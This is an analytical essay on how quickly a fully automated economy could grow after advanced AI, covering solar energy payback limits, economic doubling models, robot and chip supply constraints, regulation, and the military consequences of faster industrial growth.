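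An energy system can't double much faster than it generates the energy used to build it. If that takes T years, the system can grow at a rate of at most 1/T per year. In part four of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, "Cheap power", Binder uses today's tables for an economy that runs on solar power and finds an energy payback time of 1.6 years, which limits growth to 0.64 per year.

Solar panels could be far lighter if they only had to last a year. Binder describes a plastic film that weighs about 100 grams per square metre. Each square metre takes about 4 megajoules to make and delivers an average of 40 watts after losses, or about 3.5 megajoules a day. The film therefore takes just over a day to generate the energy used to make it, which is comparable to duckweed's doubling time.

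Most of the difference from duckweed comes from what is needed besides the solar panel. Batteries for the night and 1,000-kilometre power lines raise the energy payback time to about ten days. Adding the energy used to build the factories and the time it takes to make everything brings the fastest possible doubling time to about 16 days.

This limit applies only to energy and isn't a forecast for the economy. Nobody has built such a system, and Binder designed it with the help of an AI model. One of the battery materials has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests but would need to last a year. Robots and chips have much longer supply chains, and Binder says their limits are harder to work out. Still, the design makes it plausible that energy production could eventually double in weeks rather than years.

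Forethought compares advanced nanotechnology with fruit flies and rats. These animals are more like robots than duckweed is, because they have limbs, senses and brains. A fruit fly grows from an egg to an adult in about ten days, and a female can lay hundreds of eggs. But flies and rats eat sugars, fats and proteins made by other organisms, so a fair comparison would also include the plants, just as an estimate of a robot factory's growth has to include the mines and power stations that supply it.

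Duckweed builds itself from sunlight, water, air and dissolved minerals. Some algae and bacteria do too, and can copy themselves within a few hours in good conditions. But these organisms live in water and don't have to smelt metal, send electricity to another city or carry heavy loads. Living things show that complex machinery, including machinery that can move and learn, can copy itself in days, but not that machinery with the abilities of modern industry can do so.

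### Materials, sunlight and heat

Rapid doubling soon uses up even very large resources. People now use energy at a rate of about 18 terawatts (18 trillion watts). Based on the figures in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, covering all the world's land with the light panels would provide about 6,000 terawatts, or 330 times as much, which is between eight and nine doublings. Nobody would cover every farm, forest and city with panels, so the practical limit on land is lower.

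Floating panels would add to this. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could capture about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy does now, which is between eleven and twelve doublings. The two estimates differ by a factor of nine, or only about three years of growth at one doubling a year.

Some materials would run short earlier. Binder's panels contain iodine and caesium, and at about 100 terawatts they would use up the known reserves of both. Seawater contains much more iodine, and other designs could probably do without caesium. Copper is harder to avoid, though aluminium could replace some of it. A system covering all land would need about 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, which is more than five times current reserves and close to the highest estimates of all the copper left in the ground, including undiscovered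 deposits.

Greater efficiency would let the same energy do more, but only up to a point. The best steel and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows. So an economy that mostly made metal could not grow much without using more energy, whereas one that used its energy for computing might have far more room to improve its efficiency.

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Today's 18 terawatts, spread over the Earth's surface, come to about 0.035 watts per square metre, compared with the roughly 240 watts per square metre that the Earth sends back into space. If energy use grew a hundredfold and all of it came from nuclear or fossil fuels, the extra 3.5 watts per square metre would warm the planet by about 1°C. Further effects, such as more water vapour in the air, could raise that to about 3°C. A thousandfold increase would cause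 about 9°C of warming before any of those effects.

Solar power adds much less heat than nuclear power or fusion, because the ground would have absorbed most of the sunlight anyway. Dark panels on bright desert sand would still warm the planet somewhat, since sand reflects more light. The heat limit is therefore strictest for nuclear power and fusion, which might otherwise solve a shortage of land. A nuclear-powered economy that doubled every year would grow a hundredfold in less than seven years.

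Beyond these limits, growth would have to continue in space. Forethought estimates that solar power elsewhere in the solar system could provide about a billion times as much energy, enough for another thirty doublings.

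## How long would it take to build that industry from today's base?

Binder's doubling time of about a year applies to an economy that already makes mostly machinery, metals and buildings. Today's economy makes few machine tools and hardly any general-purpose robots, so the first doubling after full automation would take longer than later ones. AI companies can copy a program onto more computers within hours, but building robots takes metal, motors and factories. Even with AI that can do all the work, the economy would need large-scale manufacturing before it could produce much more.

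Binder expects this step to begin as an investment boom. Investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, making physical goods more expensive at first. Higher prices would give owners of idle factories a reason to reopen them, and manufacturers might employ more people for a while.

### A simple model of the start

Binder first treats the automated sector as separate from the rest of the economy. The old economy produces Y a year and invests a share f of it in the new sector, which reinvests everything it makes and grows at a rate g. If K is the new sector's capital, then each year

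increase in K = gK + fY

Starting from nothing, the sector's capital after t years is

K = (fY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Suppose it takes c dollars of capital to produce a dollar of output a year. The new sector matches the old economy when K reaches cY. If the old economy hasn't changed in the meantime, total output has then doubled, after

t = (1/g) × ln(1 + gc/f) years

The table shows the result when c is 3, roughly the figure for the American economy as a whole.

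| Share of output invested in the new sector | g = 0.3 | g = 0.6 | g = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 6.9 years | 4.5 years | 3.2 years |
| 1% | 15.0 years | 8.7 years | 5.7 years |
| 0.1% | 22.7 years | 12.5 years | 8.0 years |

The middle column is close to Binder's results, which are about five years at 13% and about twelve at 0.1%. Investing 130 times less delays the doubling by only about eight years, because the new sector soon grows mainly by reinvesting its own output.

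Growth would be hard to notice at first from total output alone. With g at 0.6 and only 0.1% of output invested, total output would be 7% higher after eight years, an average of less than 1% of extra growth a year. It would then double in the next four and a half years.

The 13% figure is an upper limit, because it is what Americans now spend on all new structures, equipment and housing, and most of that replaces things that have worn out. If investors moved all of it to the new sector, the old economy would start to shrink. At 5%, the first doubling would take six years. But a value of 3 for c is probably too high for an automated sector, because it includes housing. Halving c would make the doubling come about a year sooner.

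The model also treats all investment as interchangeable. But a firm that builds houses can't start making machine tools just because an investor offers it more money, so Binder built a second model that treats industries separately.

### Industry by industry

Machinery makes up about 1% of American output now and would make up about 17% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Machinery output must rise about sixteenfold relative to everything else, which takes four doublings. Even if it doubled every six months, that would take two years. The new machines would also need metal, power and buildings.

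Binder's second model divides the American economy into 71 industries. A computer program, acting as a planner, sets each industry's output and new capital at every moment. No industry can produce more than its existing plant allows. People keep consuming at least as much of everything as they do today, and foreign trade stays the same.

Over a long period, the planner's exact goal makes little difference to the best plan until near the end. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, after the American word for a toll motorway. On a long journey it is faster to drive to the motorway first, even if it is slightly out of the way. Likewise, a planner who wants as many shoes as possible in twenty years should first build up the machinery and metal industries, and switch to shoes near the end.

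In the model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months because so little of either is made today. Electricity and other utilities take longest because they are already a large part of the economy and power plants need a lot of capital. Since every industry uses energy, Binder treats utilities as the best single sign of how large the economy has become.

| Years until utilities have grown | 2-fold | 4-fold | 8-fold |
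|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour, plants run as now | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| With the cost of robots and computing | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| The same, with plants running round the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

These figures hold only if new plants start working as soon as somebody pays for them. Construction delays and ordinary saving slow the first doubling. The next table combines both effects for an economy whose plants run around the clock.

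| Share of output saved | Average delay before capital starts work | First doubling | Second doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | 2.6 years | 1.9 years more |
| 50% | Half a year | 4.3 years | 2.3 years more |
| 50% | One year | 5.8 years | 2.6 years more |
| 30% | None | 3.8 years | 2.8 years more |
| 30% | Half a year | 5.3 years | 3.2 years more |
| 30% | One year | 6.7 years | Over 3.3 years more |

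Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling, with the second taking about half as long. Saving more than about 70% of output does not help, because the machinery and construction industries are already growing as fast as they can at that rate. Tearing down existing buildings and equipment for their materials saves a few months at most, because people are still using most of them and a house contains little that a factory needs.

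His range is probably optimistic. All the results in the second table assume that plants run round the clock, which shortens the first doubling by more than a year and a half in the case without delays. Before there are many robots, people would have to work most of those extra night shifts. The planner also never orders the wrong machine or builds a factory whose parts don't arrive, mistakes that real investors often make, particularly in booms.

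The start could be faster for two reasons. Binder points out that the economy will probably have shifted towards automation before AI can do everything. His model also leaves out the stage in which AI directs human workers, which Forethought thinks could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Even a small part of that gain would bring the first doubling sooner.

### How fast robot production is growing

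Industry figures give a rough check on these models. The world's factories had 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) from the International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade body. The total was 9% higher than a year earlier and slightly more than double the number seven years earlier, so the latest doubling took closer to seven years than to the six that Forethought reported.

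The IFR counts programmable arms and similar machines that can move along at least three axes. It expects yearly installations to grow from just over 600,000 in 2025 to 806,000 in 2029. At that pace, installations would double in about ten years, as they did in the decade to 2024.

Production of newer kinds of robot is growing much faster. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated yearly production of five kinds.

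| Kind of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

If humanoid production kept doubling every six months, it would reach about 75 million a year by 2031. Denain and Rivière call this projection very speculative. It is easier to go from hundreds of robots to thousands than from half a million to a million, and most current buyers want humanoids for research or publicity rather than useful work.

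Humanoid sales grew quickly again in 2026, but counts vary. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) reports three for the first half of the year. Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids worldwide. Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. A Chinese industry alliance counted over 30,000 from Chinese firms alone. The highest count is more than one and a half times the lowest, so small differences in estimated growth rates mean little.

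Counterpoint's count of humanoid robots reached about 38,000 by the end of September, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力*, 2026). Most of the growth came from robots that greet, guide and entertain people in places like theme parks and shops. Factories and warehouses were still testing humanoids.

The IFR counted only about 7,000 humanoids sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* on the Bulgarian site Таралеж. Some of those were collecting training data for AI rather than making anything, and carmakers that test humanoids usually have fewer than ten each. The site also reports that Bank of America forecast 90,000 deliveries in 2026. By Counterpoint's count, firms delivered about 16,000 from July to September and would have to deliver over 50,000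 in the last three months of the year to reach that forecast.

The six-month doubling time shows that factories can expand production of a new machine quickly, but it is not yet evidence that robots are replacing workers nearly that fast.

### Factories, gears and magnets

Denain and Rivière studied earlier surges in demand, mostly in wartime, to estimate what would happen if robots suddenly became useful. They found that a surge typically multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. Output that had been growing 1.2-fold a year, for example, would grow 1.7-fold to 2.6-fold a year. For established kinds of robot, they expect such a surge to shorten the doubling time to between 10 and 16 months.

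With unlimited money, they think a Chinese firm could build a robot factory in six to nine months. Most Western countries would need at least two years, although converting an existing car plant might take only six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 staff. These numbers are small for the world economy, so neither floor space nor labour would hold back production for long.

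Gears would be harder to get. A motor spins fast but with little turning force, so each large joint needs a reducer, a precise set of gears that trades speed for force. The humanoid in the study has six reducers of one type and four of another. Manufacturers make about 3 million of the first type and 2 million of the second each year, enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else buys any. Robots with more dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers.

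But reducers are much easier to make than chips. Their makers work to thousandths of a millimetre rather than millionths, and don't need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10- to 30-fold after a surge in demand, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year.

Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, starts from car factories instead. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, weighing around 1,500 kilograms each. If half that weight could go into 80-kilogram robots, it would be enough for more than 800 million a year. This is good reason to think steel and assembly space won't run short, but today's supply of reducers would limit production to less than a thousandth of that number.

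Robot makers outside China could run short of magnets. Policy Gradients' *The robot boom has a magnet problem* estimates that refineries outside China produce enough neodymium and praseodymium, the main rare-earth metals in strong magnets, for 8.7 million robots a year, but other industries need these metals too. Mines outside China and Myanmar extract about twice as much as those refineries process, so new refineries could relieve part of the shortage. China restricts exports of dysprosium and terbium, two other metals used in magnets, but not of refined neodymium and praseodymium.

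Denain and Rivière consider both factories and parts in a scenario where demand surges at the end of 2027. They think a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. Much of the first year would be spent building factories rather than robots.

In Binder's model, 20 million robots are at work after about four years and hundreds of millions after eight. If production doubled every year, reaching a total of 20 million in the fourth year would require making robots at a rate of about 7 million a year by the end of the third. That is within the range Denain and Rivière consider plausible, but more than twice what they consider clearly achievable. Binder also models only the United States, while Denain and Rivière's figures cover the world, and China currently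 makes nearly all humanoids. Their figures could be too low, however, because they assume that people do all the work, with no robots building more robots.

Suppliers may also be slow to start. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* estimates that the parts for one humanoid cost $30,000 to $150,000, whereas Binder assumes $30,000 for the finished machine. Parts makers won't invest in cheaper mass production until they see more demand, and buyers are waiting for lower prices. Melonee Wise, a former executive at the robot maker Agility Robotics, says in IEEE Spectrum's *Reality Is Ruining the Humanoid Robot Hype* that nobody has found a use that needs several thousand humanoids at one site.

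That standoff would end quickly if a humanoid could do most factory jobs. But the IFR said in May 2026 that humanoids would not become general factory helpers in the near or medium term. Its members mostly sell conventional robots, so they have a commercial reason to doubt humanoids, but the small factory trials of 2026 are consistent with the forecast.

### Why some products grow so quickly

AI computing has grown about as fast as any large industry. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers, which are large groups of AI chips working together, had doubled every nine months since 2019. The number of chips and the performance per chip each rose about 1.6-fold a year. Hardware cost and power use each doubled every year. Cost and power are better measures than performance of how fast industry can build things, because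 better chip designs raise performance without requiring more factories.

Solar power has grown more slowly but on a larger scale. The world had about one terawatt of solar panels in early 2022 and about two by late 2024. Panels supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity in 2024.

Like the fast-growing sectors Hanson described, the makers of all these products could draw on a much larger economy. A firm that doubles its output of humanoids from 16,000 to 32,000 can order cameras from an industry that makes 7 billion a year, and the extra orders will hardly affect its suppliers. The owner of a new data centre can hire electricians who would otherwise have wired offices. If every industry doubled at once, none could expand by taking workers and materials from the others.

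Full automation would supply the workers, but the economy would still have to make the extra steel, cameras and power plants. Binder's model accounts for this, so it is a better guide than the growth of any single product.

China's industrial boom may be the closest real comparison. Chinese steel production doubled in about four years after 2000, and electricity generation doubled in about six. Both industries were already large, and construction and machinery grew alongside them. China invested around 40% of its output, could move tens of millions of people from farms to factories and construction sites, and bought ore and advanced machines abroad.

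Doubling the electricity supply in four to five years would be only somewhat faster than what China achieved, and robots would do the work that migrating farm workers did there. Binder's estimate is therefore believable for a country that builds the way China did. The United States has not expanded its supply at anything near that speed for decades, so five to ten years seems a more cautious estimate there, even after full automation.

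### Chips and electricity

The first robots might need fewer advanced chips than one would expect. On Binder's assumptions, a server with eight AI chips could run about 30 robots. Twenty million robots would then need about 670,000 servers, or 5.3 million chips, and the industry already sells millions of AI chips a year. But if controlling a robot took ten times as much computing, the same robots would need 53 million chips, and AI that does office work and research would need chips too.

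Manufacturers can't increase the supply of the most advanced chips quickly. TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started mass production there around the end of 2024. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, and it sells a few dozen of them a year. In late 2025, demand for memory chips suddenly outgrew supply, and orders for AI data centres drove up prices for makers of phones and personal computers too.

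Robots could eventually help build this industry. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a feedback loop in which robots build and run chip factories and the mines that supply them, and the extra chips produce better AI that designs better robots. The loop can't speed up the first doubling much, though, because it starts only when there are already many capable robots. A country that wanted the chips earlier would have to build the plants with human workers.

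Expanding the electricity supply is the larger task. Binder assumes a robot draws about one kilowatt and a server about twelve, so 20 million robots and their servers would use around 28 gigawatts, roughly 6% of average US electricity consumption. Most of the extra demand in his model comes from the metal, machinery and construction industries.

The United States has about 1,300 gigawatts of generating capacity and has recently added around 50 gigawatts a year. Doubling that capacity in four and a half years would mean adding an average of nearly 300 gigawatts a year, about six times the recent rate. China added more than 350 gigawatts of wind and solar power in 2024. So a large industrial country can add capacity that fast, although a gigawatt of solar panels produces much less electricity over a year than a gigawatt of gas or nuclear capacity.

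Getting permission for a project can take longer than building it. American power plants that opened in 2023 typically did so nearly five years after their developers applied for a grid connection. Binder's model includes construction delays but not waits like these.

A waiting list does less harm than slow building if firms can apply well in advance, since no steel or concrete sits idle while an application is pending. But it would be very damaging at the start of a sudden boom, when firms want plants that nobody has applied for yet. Some data centre owners avoid the wait by generating their own power on site, usually with gas turbines, and automated factories could do the same if turbine makers could meet the demand.

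### Rules and slow adoption

Even after factories can make capable robots, other firms may take years to adopt them. Adoption of today's robots varies widely between countries. South Korean manufacturers have 1,066 industrial robots per 10,000 employees and German manufacturers have 469, while the world average is 152 (IFR, 2026). If manufacturers everywhere had as many robots per employee as South Korea's, the world would have seven times as many, without any new technology.

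Differences in industry and wages, rather than slow adoption, explain part of the gap. South Korea makes a lot of cars and electronics, which suit today's robots, while low wages make robots a poor bargain in many countries. A general-purpose robot that learned from instructions would also save firms the engineering work that makes robot arms expensive to install. Still, firms don't always use a technology as soon as they can buy it.

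Binder argues that AI workers will spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains, which needed roads and railways first. He notes that people adopted generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet. He also says a few years of slow adoption hardly matter when nobody knows whether AI that can do all human mental work will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

That last point holds for predicting the year when growth speeds up. It helps less in predicting how long the build-out takes after capable AI arrives, because a few more years could double that time. Adopting a chatbot is also much easier than rebuilding a factory, so the robot figures, which have grown slowly, are a better guide to physical work.

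Regulators are likely to add to the delay. Todd expects the first capable robots to be clumsy, which would limit demand outside places such as warehouses, where robots can be useful without human dexterity. In some jobs, governments may require robots to be safer than people, as they do with self-driving cars. He also thinks a public backlash could keep robots out of many uses. Such rules would affect shops, hospitals and homes more than fenced industrial sites with nobody inside, so they would slow consumption of robot services more than the growth of automated industry.

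### Would competition defeat restraint?

Governments could also deliberately stop an industrial explosion, though Binder thinks they would find this very hard. If one American state banned automated factories, investors would build them in another. If the United States gave them up, China would soon have a far larger industrial base. If both held back, they would still have to stop every other country, and the temptation to build would remain.

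The simple model of the start partly supports him. Suppose a country with half a percent of world output, about the size of the United Arab Emirates' economy, invested 13% of its own output in an automated sector that grew at a rate of 0.6. That sector would match the world's present output after about 13 years. A country with a fifth of world output would need about seven years. The smaller country starts with a fortieth of the resources but reaches that level only six years later, so a ban that left out small countries might not work for long.

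The calculation assumes that the small country can get everything it needs, which is doubtful. It would have to import nearly all its first machine tools, robots and chips, and some of these have very few suppliers. The Netherlands, for example, could block exports of the most advanced lithography machines on its own. A few governments could therefore slow everyone else down in the early years, while automated industry still depends on imports, but they would lose that power as other countries began making their own equipment.

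Governments sometimes restrict a valuable technology despite competition. Binder mentions that the United States put export controls on Claude Fable 5, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, days after its release because of its hacking abilities. Таралеж reports that Chinese regulators have begun to slow the rush of humanoid robot makers onto the stock market. Neither case tests a lasting ban, because the American controls were temporary and the Chinese measures limit how firms raise money rather than how many robots they make.

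Moving to a neighboring place with looser rules can also be harder than Binder suggests. Some of the richest American cities have blocked new housing for decades, even though builders and future residents would gain enormously from it, and cheaper places have not replaced those cities. Factories can move more easily than cities, but they still need ports, power lines and suppliers nearby, and countries that have these often have strict rules too.

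Competition is therefore a good reason to doubt that a worldwide ban would last for decades, especially if only a few countries supported it. It is a weaker reason to expect a fast start, because the countries that could build quickest also have permits, export controls and trade disputes that affect everyone else. A five-year delay at that stage would be as long as Binder's first doubling.

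## How quickly would faster production become military strength?

A country that builds automated industry a few years before its rivals might gain a large military advantage or hardly any, depending largely on how fast economies are growing. A country two years ahead of a rival on the same growth path produces 7% more than the rival if output doubles every twenty years, and four times as much if output doubles every year.

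### What a lead is worth

If two countries follow the same path and one is L years ahead, its output is larger by a factor of

2^(L/T)

where T is the doubling time.

| Length of lead | Doubling every 20 years | Doubling every 4 years | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.02 | 1.09 | 1.4 |
| 2 years | 1.07 | 1.4 | 4 |
| 5 years | 1.2 | 2.4 | 32 |

A fast-growing country could also outproduce the rest of the world combined. Suppose it starts with a quarter of world output, about the American share, while output elsewhere keeps doubling every twenty years. It would overtake the rest of the world in about 1.7 years if its output doubled every year, and in about eight years if its output doubled every four. A country starting with 1% of world output would need about seven years at the faster pace and about 33 at the slower one.

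These figures assume that technology doesn't spread, that rivals don't respond, and that the leader can use all its new capacity. They also assume that the leader grows at full speed from the start. If the first doubling took four years and later ones two, as Binder estimates for electricity generation during the build-up, the country with a quarter of world output would need about 5.7 years instead of 1.7.

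How quickly technology spreads could matter even more. If the rest of the world also began doubling its output yearly, two years after the leader, the leader's share of world output would level off at about 55%. If the rest of the world began after one year, the leader's share would level off at 39%, and it would never outproduce the others combined.

### Weapons without workers or soldiers

Binder argues that military power still rests on industrial capacity, and that an automated economy could outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon. It would need no workers in its arms factories and ever fewer soldiers. A state with a small population could then have far more firepower than a much more populous one without automated industry. He thinks many countries have enough raw materials for this.

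Shulman told 80,000 Hours that countries that stayed out of rapid growth could face rivals with economies 10, 100 and then 1,000 times as large as their own. At one doubling a year, rivals that started at the same size would reach those multiples in about 3.3, 6.6 and 10 years. He expects military competition to be the strongest pressure on governments to allow rapid growth. Many countries have restricted civilian nuclear power, and none became militarily helpless as a result. But the great powers all either built nuclear weapons or relied on an ally that had them.

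Building a weapon in very large numbers could also change what it can do. Will MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, told 80,000 Hours that the risk of human extinction from a nuclear war is very low today, but could be very high if a vastly larger economy built far larger arsenals. He says the same of drones, which automated factories might make by the trillion.

This argument is convincing for weapons that factories can already make, but less so as a general rule about power. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the destructive power of the world's explosives grew ten-thousandfold between 1925 and the 1980s. The world economy grew far less, so most of that increase came from a new kind of weapon.

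### Could one country outgrow the world?

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares national leads in AI with the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether a country could become dominant through faster growth, without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions tentative.

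If every country grows at the same steady rate, their relative sizes never change. But if growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, a big country pulls further and further ahead. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

Y = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time in years, and k is the same for every country. The growth rate is k times current output. The next table applies the formula to two economies that don't trade, one starting at 60 and growing by 30% a year, the other starting at 40 and growing by 20%.

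| Years | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 2 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 3 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 3.3 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives the larger economy infinite output after three years and four months, so it must fail before then. It also assumes that being larger makes a country grow faster, which is not generally true today because small countries use ideas and buy machines from the rest of the world.

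Davidson accepts that trade changes the result. If the United States had 25% of world output and cut itself off, the countries producing the other 75% could trade with each other and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs to start with more than half of world output. The United States and its allies together already have that much. Davidson thinks the United States might reach it alone, because Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%.

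The British comparison looks too generous. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimates that Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold between 1500 and 1870, but only tripled between 1700 and 1870, from about 3% to 9%. If the United States' share tripled, it would produce roughly half of world output, which is Davidson's threshold.

No country makes everything it needs. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut every country's output to a third of its previous level, because countries would have to recreate supply chains such as the one for computer chips. An economy that doubled every year would make up that loss in about 1.6 years. A government that cared mainly about dominance might accept that loss, but it would come when the country was most exposed to rivals.

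Davidson finds the spread of technology the most convincing objection. Followers can copy what the leader has to discover, and American AI companies would have strong reasons to sell their services abroad. Their AI might teach workers in German factories to build robots, which would then build more robots there. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only with a large, coordinated effort to stop technology spreading. He thinks the most likely form of this effort is a group of allies extending today's export controls on AI chips.

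Governments have found it hard to stop rivals from copying even their most secret weapons. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, with help from spies. If output doubled every year, though, a four-year lead would mean a 16-fold difference in output, so copying that slowly might not be enough to keep up.

Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled this contest for RAND, an American research organisation. The model follows a leader and a follower, and the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have. Using AI widely produces experience that improves it, and better AI leads to wider use. Meanwhile imitation and saturated markets close the gaps. If hardware is plentiful and the technology gap doesn't widen by itself, the lead grows when

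β × ρ > a × b

The lead grows if βρ is greater than ab. β is how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ is how strongly better technology increases use. a and b are the yearly rates at which the gaps in technology and use would close by themselves. If β and ρ are both 0.2, βρ is 0.04. With a at 0.15 and b at 0.25, ab is 0.0375, so the lead grows. If followers copied technology twice as fast, ab would be 0.075 and the lead would fade.

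Sytsma ran the model thousands of times with different values. Early leads faded in about a fifth of the runs. The leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's after 20 years in 39% to 62% of them, depending on how long the leader's head start lasted and how quickly capital adjusted.

These percentages are not probabilities, and Sytsma does not present them as forecasts. In 96% of the runs with a 100-fold gap, better AI directly helped the leader improve its AI faster, but the range of values he chose builds that assumption into about five-eighths of all runs. His more useful finding is that followers gained most by acting while the gap was small. Once the leader was five times as rich, even strong restrictions on its technology and hardware prevented only 12% of the 100-fold gaps in which AI progress reinforced itself.

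### Would authoritarian states build faster?

MacAskill worries that rapid industrial growth would favour authoritarian states. They can force people to save more, as Stalin did when he built up Soviet industry, and can ignore environmental rules that slow construction. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility of such a state losing the race to develop advanced AI but still winning industrial dominance.

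The saving rate could make a large difference. With the capital that American manufacturers now use, a country that reinvested half its output could catch up in just under five years with a rival twice its size that reinvested a fifth of its own.

But authoritarian states might not gain much of an advantage from forcing people to save if, as Shulman expects, very high returns led people everywhere to save more. Democracies have also redirected their economies quickly when they felt threatened, as the United States did in the 1940s. And high investment didn't keep the Soviet economy growing fast, partly because planners used so much of it poorly. Authoritarian states probably do have an edge in getting permission to build.

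Democracies might also change. Binder points out that governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, which has helped hold rulers to account. Rulers who live off oil revenue can already ignore their people. He fears that full automation could put every government in that position.

### American aircraft in the Second World War

The United States is the best-known case of a country turning industry into military strength. In May 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt called for the capacity to make 50,000 aircraft a year. The table gives rounded official figures for military aircraft.

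| Year | Aircraft made | Multiple of the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,000 | |
| 1941 | 19,000 | 3.2 |
| 1942 | 48,000 | 2.5 |
| 1943 | 86,000 | 1.8 |
| 1944 | 96,000 | 1.1 |

Production rose 16-fold in four years, an average of one doubling a year. The total weight produced rose even more, because factories made more heavy bombers.

The whole economy grew much more slowly than aircraft production. Official figures show real output rising by about three-quarters between 1940 and 1944, fast enough to double in about five years. That estimate is uncertain because the government controlled many prices. Aircraft makers could grow faster because they took workers, metal and factory space from the rest of the economy, and because millions of people were unemployed in 1940. Military spending rose from about 2% of output to more than a third.

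Converting and building factories still took time. British and French orders had begun to expand the aircraft industry before Roosevelt's speech, and carmakers didn't stop making civilian cars until February 1942. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in Michigan in the spring of 1941. The plant took about a year and a half to turn out its first complete bombers, in the autumn of 1942, and about three years to reach its full rate of one an hour, in 1944.

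A sector can therefore double every year without robots, at least for a while. But the case also shows how much a rival could do without economic growth. A country that raised military spending from 2% of output to 40% would spend 20 times as much, an increase that would otherwise take more than four annual doublings. It could do this only once, and the leader could do it too. Still, if the leader kept spending 2%, its rivals would have years to respond.

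### Drones in Ukraine

Ukraine has expanded weapons production even faster since Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Ukrainian officials' figures imply that the country made a few thousand small attack drones in 2022, several hundred thousand in 2023 and about two million in 2024. The government planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. These are wartime claims and don't always cover the same types of drone, so only the general scale is reliable.

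If drone production in 2022 was 5,000, it rose 400-fold in two years, doubling about every three months. Planned purchases for 2025 suggest that growth then slowed to roughly one doubling a year. Early growth was fast because production started from a tiny base and could draw on a large existing supply of consumer electronics, much of it from China. Small drones are also cheap. At $500 each, two million would cost about $1 billion, or around half a percent of Ukraine's yearly output.

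In early 2025, analysts at the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research organisation, estimated that small drones accounted for 60% to 70% of the Russian equipment that Ukraine damaged or destroyed. They also found that most small attack drones failed to reach their targets. Russia also expanded its production, to more than a million drones in 2024, and both sides kept changing designs to get around each other's jamming. Ukraine's 400-fold rise in output helped it hold out against a larger opponent but was not enough to win the war.

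### Stocks, designs and training

Yearly output can overstate a leader's strength because weapons last. Suppose two countries each start with a stockpile equal to ten years of production at their current rate. One keeps producing at that rate, while the other doubles its production every year. Neither scraps or loses any weapons.

| Years | Ratio of yearly output | Ratio of total weapons |
|---|---|---|
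| 1 | 2 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.6 |

After three years, the leader makes eight times as many weapons but owns only about 50% more. Stocks matter less if new weapons make old ones obsolete, or in a long war, because armies use up weapons quickly. They matter most in a short war, such as Germany's six-week defeat of France in 1940, which ended long before American factories could make a difference.

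Total output is also a poor guide to how many weapons a country makes. In 2024 NATO estimated that Russia was producing about 3 million artillery shells a year. The United States and Europe, with a combined economy many times larger, could make about 1.2 million for Ukraine.

Engineers must design and test a new weapon before mass production can begin. Most American combat aircraft in World War II came from designs started before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The B-29 bomber took more than four years from the Army's first request to its first combat mission. AI could shorten the design work, but crews would still have to find out how weapons behave in bad weather, under jamming and against an enemy who adapts.

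Forces also need fuel, spare parts and people who know how to use their weapons. Germany made about 40,000 aircraft in 1944, more than in any other year of the war, but its air force ran short of fuel and trained pilots and lost control of the skies. Binder's automated forces would not need pilots, and once one machine had learned a skill, every machine could run the same software. They would still need fuel or electricity in the right place, and commanders would need tactics for using them together, which armies can't fully test without fighting.

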